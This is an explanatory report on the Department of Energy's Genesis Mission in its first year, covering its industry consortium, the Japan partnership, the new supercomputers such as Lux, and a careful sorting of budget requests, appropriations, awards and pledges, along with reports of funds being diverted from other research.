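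On July 22 the Department of Energy (2026) counted all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 outside companies, nonprofits and philanthropic bodies as members of the consortium, which makes 63 in all. A later total of about 70 would be a large increase if it covered only outside members, but a small one if it included DOE's own sites. DOE was also starting to recruit universities, which could raise the number quickly without adding another AI company.

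In July 2026, FedScoop's *Energy adds more AI startups to Genesis Mission Consortium* reported that Scale AI was joining and that Emerald AI and SambaNova Systems had joined in the preceding weeks. Scale AI gave FedScoop the news before announcing it. A company spokesperson said Scale AI could offer evaluation benchmarks and AI agents, among other things, but the article does not identify anything the company had delivered to the mission.

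### Reflection AI and models built for science

In May 2026 Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, agreed to supply its models to the national laboratories. DOE would be able to adapt the models to its own data, and Reflection would use DOE's computers for the mission's research projects, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, told Axios, "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." He compared it to doing rocket science without being allowed to take the rocket apart.

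Laskin has a commercial interest in this claim, and it goes too far. Scientists can use a closed model to write code or search the literature without seeing its weights. The case for open weights is stronger when researchers need to retrain a model on unusual data, examine how it reached an answer, or repeat an analysis years later with the same version. A laboratory that holds the weights is also less vulnerable if the supplier changes the model or has a dispute with the government. But in May Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model to the public, though it planned to do so later in the year.

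DOE also wanted help with models designed for science from the start. In December 2025 it had two requests for information open, neither of which offered funding to build a model. One was on partnerships for "transformational" AI models and the other was on AI for national security. Responses to both were due in January 2026.

The Transformational AI Models Consortium, a group of laboratory teams separate from the Genesis Mission Consortium, will build "self-improving AI models" using the Department of Energy's data, facilities and expertise, according to the department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. Department slides from March 2026 describe a team that is to connect outside companies with laboratory teams and write standard intellectual property terms for "lightweight agreements", so that each project does not need a long negotiation. Other teams work on preparing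 data, evaluating models, and safety and security.

### The Japan partnership

Japan became the mission's first international partner on June 4, 2026. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) describes 11 joint teams from 12 US national laboratories, one DOE user facility and 12 Japanese research institutions. Wilkinson attended the press event at DOE headquarters and photographed Gil with two Japanese vice ministers.

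FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* reported that the institutions had already formed working groups on some of the mission's AI challenges. The agreement had gone further than a memorandum because institutions had taken on particular subjects, but it was too early for results.

### The new supercomputers

DOE has announced five new machines for its science laboratories, but only Lux is clearly running. It is at Oak Ridge, which deployed it with AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), according to a laboratory release reposted on Targeted News Service. Lux entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in 14th place on November 16, 2026. Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux uses AMD's processors and AI accelerators and is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal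 with DOE.

The TOP500 ranking is better evidence than a launch announcement, because a machine has to complete a standard calculation to be listed. But it is not a good guide to Lux's speed at AI. The test solves a huge set of equations in the high-precision arithmetic used for simulations, so a machine built mainly for AI can rank below an older one that is much slower at training models.

The other four machines are at different laboratories and have different partners:

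- **Discovery** is Oak Ridge's next flagship supercomputer and the second machine in the AMD deal.
- **Equinox** and **Solstice** are partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia at Argonne.
- **Doudna** is the next main machine at the Berkeley computing centre, where it will follow Perlmutter.

DOE's March slides put all five on a timeline but do not show their sizes, who will own the partnership machines, or how DOE and the companies will divide the computing time. The May slides give a total for DOE's supercomputers of more than 4 zettaflops (4,000 billion billion calculations a second), using about 230 megawatts of power. The zettaflops figure is for low-precision arithmetic, so it cannot be compared with TOP500 scores, and the slides do not list the machines it includes.

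DOE's November 24 anniversary fact sheet lists one AI supercomputer, Lux, as deployed in the mission's first year. This suggests that Equinox and Solstice were not yet in service. Discovery and Doudna do not appear to be running either. Meanwhile, researchers have the older machines: Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and Perlmutter at Berkeley.

NNSA is making separate purchases for weapons work and other security research. In July, NNSA (2026) described plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. NNSA already has a new classified cloud, set up with AWS, that will host its first Genesis Mission work, according to another NNSA release (2026).

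FedScoop reported on the cloud from an AWS conference in Washington on June 30, where NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, argued that such services help the government keep pace with industry. FedScoop gave the supercomputers less attention. Its listing of DOE stories from around June and July 2026 includes stories on the cloud, the Japan partnership, Scale AI and Zimmer's interview, but none devoted to Lux, Discovery, Equinox, Solstice or Doudna.

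## Budget requests, awards and pledges

By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had been linked to sums ranging from $60 million to more than $5 billion. These can't be meaningfully added because they measure different things and some overlap.

### Four kinds of figure

A request is what the President asks Congress for, and an appropriation is the law that lets an agency spend. An award is money the agency has decided to give to a particular team. A pledge is a promise of future support, such as cash or computing time.

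The same money can be reported as a request, an appropriation, an award and a commitment. Suppose DOE requests $10 million for fusion research, Congress appropriates it, DOE awards it to a university, and the White House lists the award among federal commitments to the mission. The four announcements add up to $40 million, but the university has only $10 million to spend.

When Congress has not finished its annual spending bills, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at existing levels. It can add exceptions, called anomalies, for particular programmes. DOE has been working under a continuing resolution since fiscal year 2027 began on October 1.

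| Kind | Amount | What it is for | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | $1.2 billion | DOE's AI and quantum office | Money already appropriated for hydrogen |
| Request | $7.14 billion | DOE's Office of Science | Includes some AI work |
| Appropriation | $265 million | AI provisions of the 2025 tax law | Paid for part of the December 2025 awards |
| Draft appropriation | $60 million | House committee's sum for two supercomputers | Alternative to the Senate draft |
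| Draft appropriation | Up to $467.8 million | Senate committee's ceiling for Genesis work | Alternative to the House bill |
| Award | Over $320 million | Platform, models, data and robotics | Drawn partly from the tax law |
| Award | $250 million | 278 teams chosen in July 2026 | May be part of the $5 billion pledge |
| Award | $159 million | 12 larger projects chosen in October 2026 | May be part of the $5 billion pledge |
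| Pledge | Over $5 billion | Contributions from federal agencies | May include DOE's awards and future appropriations |
| Pledge | $2.5 billion | Contributions from companies | Probably includes most of July's $800 million |

### The requests and Congress's response

The $1.2 billion was for fiscal year 2027. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that it would support the Lux, Equinox and Solstice supercomputers, related upgrades at the laboratories, and quantum computing. DOE wanted to use funds that Congress had already appropriated for hydrogen hubs, so the $1.2 billion does not appear in the department's headline budget total. The office was also supposed to coordinate DOE's work on Genesis, but IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* points out that the President did not directly request money for the mission itself.

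Wilkinson reported in November that both chambers had rejected the $1.2 billion. Neither chamber's alternative is law yet. In May the House Appropriations Committee proposed $60 million for Lux and Equinox, according to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026). The committee refused to fund any future AI supercomputers at the laboratories until it understood their infrastructure, operations and costs in later years.

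The committee may also have objected to where the money would come from. Legis1 reports that the committee rejected a $4.7 billion transfer from the infrastructure law, which would have funded AI and quantum work and a new $3.5 billion account for coal, gas, nuclear and other steady sources of power. Subtracting that account leaves exactly $1.2 billion for AI and quantum work, so the AI request seems to have been rejected along with a much larger and more contentious one.

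The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on November 12. According to Wilkinson, the draft recommended up to roughly $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices. The Senate figure is about a fifth of the $2.4 billion a year in the original FASST bill. It is not comparable with the House's $60 million, which covers only two machines.

The President also asked to cut the Office of Science, which funds much of DOE's basic research, to $7.14 billion. Zhang described this as a 13% cut, while AIP's May newsletter called it 15%, apparently because they used different baselines. The House Appropriations Committee said its own figure of $8.525 billion was $125 million above the 2026 level, which implies a 2026 level of $8.4 billion and a 15% cut. Zhang's 13% implies a baseline of about $8.2 billion.

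The cuts would take 54% from biological and environmental research and 20% from basic energy sciences, but only 1% from advanced computing. The House committee's small increase for the office as a whole shows that it was willing to support AI, including Genesis, without accepting those cuts.

### The December 11 deadline

The House passed the current continuing resolution on September 1 (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026). It expires on December 11. By late November, another stopgap looked likely. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, said he wasn't hearing anybody talk about finishing the annual bills, only about a resolution lasting until February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

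There was still no deal on December 7. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that the Senate was preparing a large package that would fund the government into early 2027, while House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. If Congress passes another stopgap, DOE will probably have to wait until 2027 to learn what it can spend on Genesis, unless lawmakers add an exception. Trapnell mentions missile defence and firefighting among the exceptions the White House wanted, but not Genesis. If Congress passes nothing, funding will lapse for the third time in 2026.

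### What DOE has awarded

Gil announced DOE's first Genesis awards, worth more than $320 million, at the December 2025 House hearing. DOE says they were for the American Science Cloud, the models consortium, 14 robotics and automation projects, and 37 projects to prepare data and develop models. Part of the money came from the 2025 tax law, which IFP says gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for NNSA. The rest came from other DOE appropriations.

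In March 2026 DOE opened a $293 million competition for teams working on the mission's challenges. DOE's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) described Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. Gil told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the competition drew about two and a half times the response of DOE's next largest solicitation.

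The Department of Energy (DOE) chose 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. FedScoop reported that $250 million of the $293 million was "already allocated", but this was premature because the teams still had to negotiate terms. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) states that selection is not a commitment to provide funding and that DOE may withdraw a selection for any reason during negotiations.

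The largest project, on nuclear energy, is to receive $60 million over three years. This is almost a quarter of the $250 million and four times the advertised maximum for Phase II. DOE did not explain the discrepancy in its release. The other 277 projects would average about $690,000 each, which fits FedScoop's report that most were Phase I. Most of the projects DOE chose are therefore small and short, and their teams must show results quickly to compete for more funding.

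In October DOE added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six Phase I projects. One, led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will build a computer replica of the company's SPARC fusion device to simulate and improve its operation. Another, led by Fermilab, will use AI to design microchips that can survive radiation and extreme cold.

The October Phase II awards alone came to $159 million, but by FedScoop's July figures, only $43 million of the original $293 million budget was left. DOE may have enlarged the competition, or the $293 million may have covered only the first part of three-year awards. In that case, later payments could depend on future appropriations.

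The project counts also differ slightly. The July and October selections total 296, but the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297. DOE describes this as the total "across the Genesis Mission portfolio", so it may include a project from outside the competition. The announcements support a count of 296 for the competition itself.

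Also in October, DOE announced $96 million for early-career researchers, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). This funding is separate from the $159 million.

Phase I teams that want a Phase II award must apply by December 17, according to *The Genesis Mission*, NJIT's guide to the competition. The continuing resolution expires six days earlier, so teams may have to propose three years of work before anyone knows DOE's budget for the first year.

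### How much of the pledged money is new?

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from over 15 agencies. According to *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the agencies will contribute awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. An agency might therefore count access to something it already has, such as a telescope archive built years ago. The announcement does not give a sum for each agency or the amount that is cash.

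Some press coverage made the pledge sound more like a budget. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the government had pledged to "spend" the money. The summary of *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) could be read as saying that the money would go to the 278 projects. They would then get an average of $18 million each, more than the advertised maximum for even a large project.

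Little of the $5 billion appears to be new money. Kovac reported that Kratsios told the House Science Committee the funds would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, while overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Agencies would therefore mostly redirect existing budgets or count work they had already planned.

AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that the Department of Defense said it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion from 2027, and that NASA's administrator estimated a contribution of more than $100 million over the next few years. Together they account for about $1.6 billion. Most of this was to come from 2027 budgets that Congress had not passed, so part of the pledge assumed that Congress would approve the money.

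The $5 billion may also include DOE's own awards. GovConWire, a trade outlet for government contractors, lists the 278 projects in a section on how much each agency is committing, so adding the $250 million to the $5 billion could count it twice.

Pledges from outside partners are separate from the federal ones and harder to value. In July the Department of Energy (DOE) put the consortium's commitments at more than $800 million, including computing credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. By November, Wilkinson was reporting $2.5 billion from "industry partners". The July figure also covered nonprofits and philanthropies, so the two totals may not be comparable, and Wilkinson gives no breakdown to explain the rise. DOE's $1 billion partnership with Japan is another pledge, and it is unclear whether either total includes it.

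Google pledged $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. DOE did not say in its July announcement how it valued such in-kind contributions. If the $40 million is the list price, providing the service may cost Google much less, and a buyer as large as DOE might have negotiated a discount. For example, if DOE could have bought the same service at half price and its researchers used only half the credits, the pledge would have saved the department $10 million.

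The $2.5 billion in pledges cannot replace the same amount in appropriations, because tokens and computing time cannot be used to pay a graduate student or repair an X-ray source. They are still useful to the mission, which needs a lot of both.

### FedScoop's search for a total cost

FedScoop asked about the mission's cost early and kept returning to it. In its February 2026 interview, Gil compared his leadership strategy to a table whose four legs are mission, team, infrastructure and budget. He discussed the first three but declined to say how much the mission was expected to cost.

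At AI Talks in April, Coe, the chief of staff, could not define a total either. Unlike Gil, Coe acknowledged a shortfall, but nobody can measure it without knowing the total.

Gil was more open in November, when he told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact. He called Genesis a "decade-long endeavor" that could not achieve its ambitions "without Congress making it their own". In June he had told Axios that Congress needed to appropriate more for science and pass a bipartisan law establishing the mission. He still gave Wilkinson no total, and the article does not identify any work DOE delayed or dropped for lack of money.

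Like reporters, the House committee wants a cost figure for Genesis. It asked DOE for a briefing on how much support the programme would need in future years, and withheld money for later supercomputers partly because it did not know their long-term costs. DOE's reluctance to give a figure may therefore be making it harder to get the money. Officials have reason to be cautious, because an estimate for a ten-year programme with 26 challenges would be very uncertain and opponents could hold DOE to it. They could still publish a range, or the cost of the first few years.

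### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

Without a large new appropriation, Genesis has to draw on money that could have gone to other research. IFP found that most of its funding came from DOE's regular annual appropriations or the laboratories' discretionary research funds. Some of this money supported work that the Office of Science was already funding. Relabeling an existing project as part of Genesis, such as a fusion project that already used AI, doesn't reduce its funding, but researchers lose money if DOE shrinks their grants to pay for a new competition.

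According to *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* (Almeida, April 2026), nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that DOE would cut their 2026 programme budgets by roughly a third and redirect the money to Genesis, even though Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding fairly steady. The post appeared on the blog of Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, so it is weaker evidence than a budget document or a statement from a named physicist would be.

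Another post, Granted AI's *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, put the amount at nearly 10% of the office's $8.4 billion budget. That would be about $840 million, almost three times the $293 million competition. The competition also involved five other DOE offices, and the tax law helped pay for the December 2025 awards. The published awards therefore do not account for a 10% shift, though DOE could have moved money without announcing it.

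In an interview published on November 20, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

DOE's budget request shows that it was willing to make such trade-offs in 2027. Zhang's April article quotes the department as saying that consolidating "several core research efforts" in computing would allow more investment in supercomputers, quantum science and AI. The request would also cut Earth and environmental modelling by 76% and focus what remained on using AI and taking part in Genesis. These proposals were for a later year, so they do not prove that DOE cut nuclear physics grants in 2026, but they make the reports of those cuts more plausible.

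There is a similar argument about NSF. FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* (2026) reported in July that House Democrats had pressed Kratsios about whether NSF funds might be redirected. His denial concerned who chooses the grants, not which research loses money to Genesis.

The best test for DOE would be to compare what each Office of Science programme spent on research grants in 2025 and 2026, counting relabelled projects separately. If nuclear physics grants fell while the programme's appropriation held steady, Gil would need to explain where the money went.
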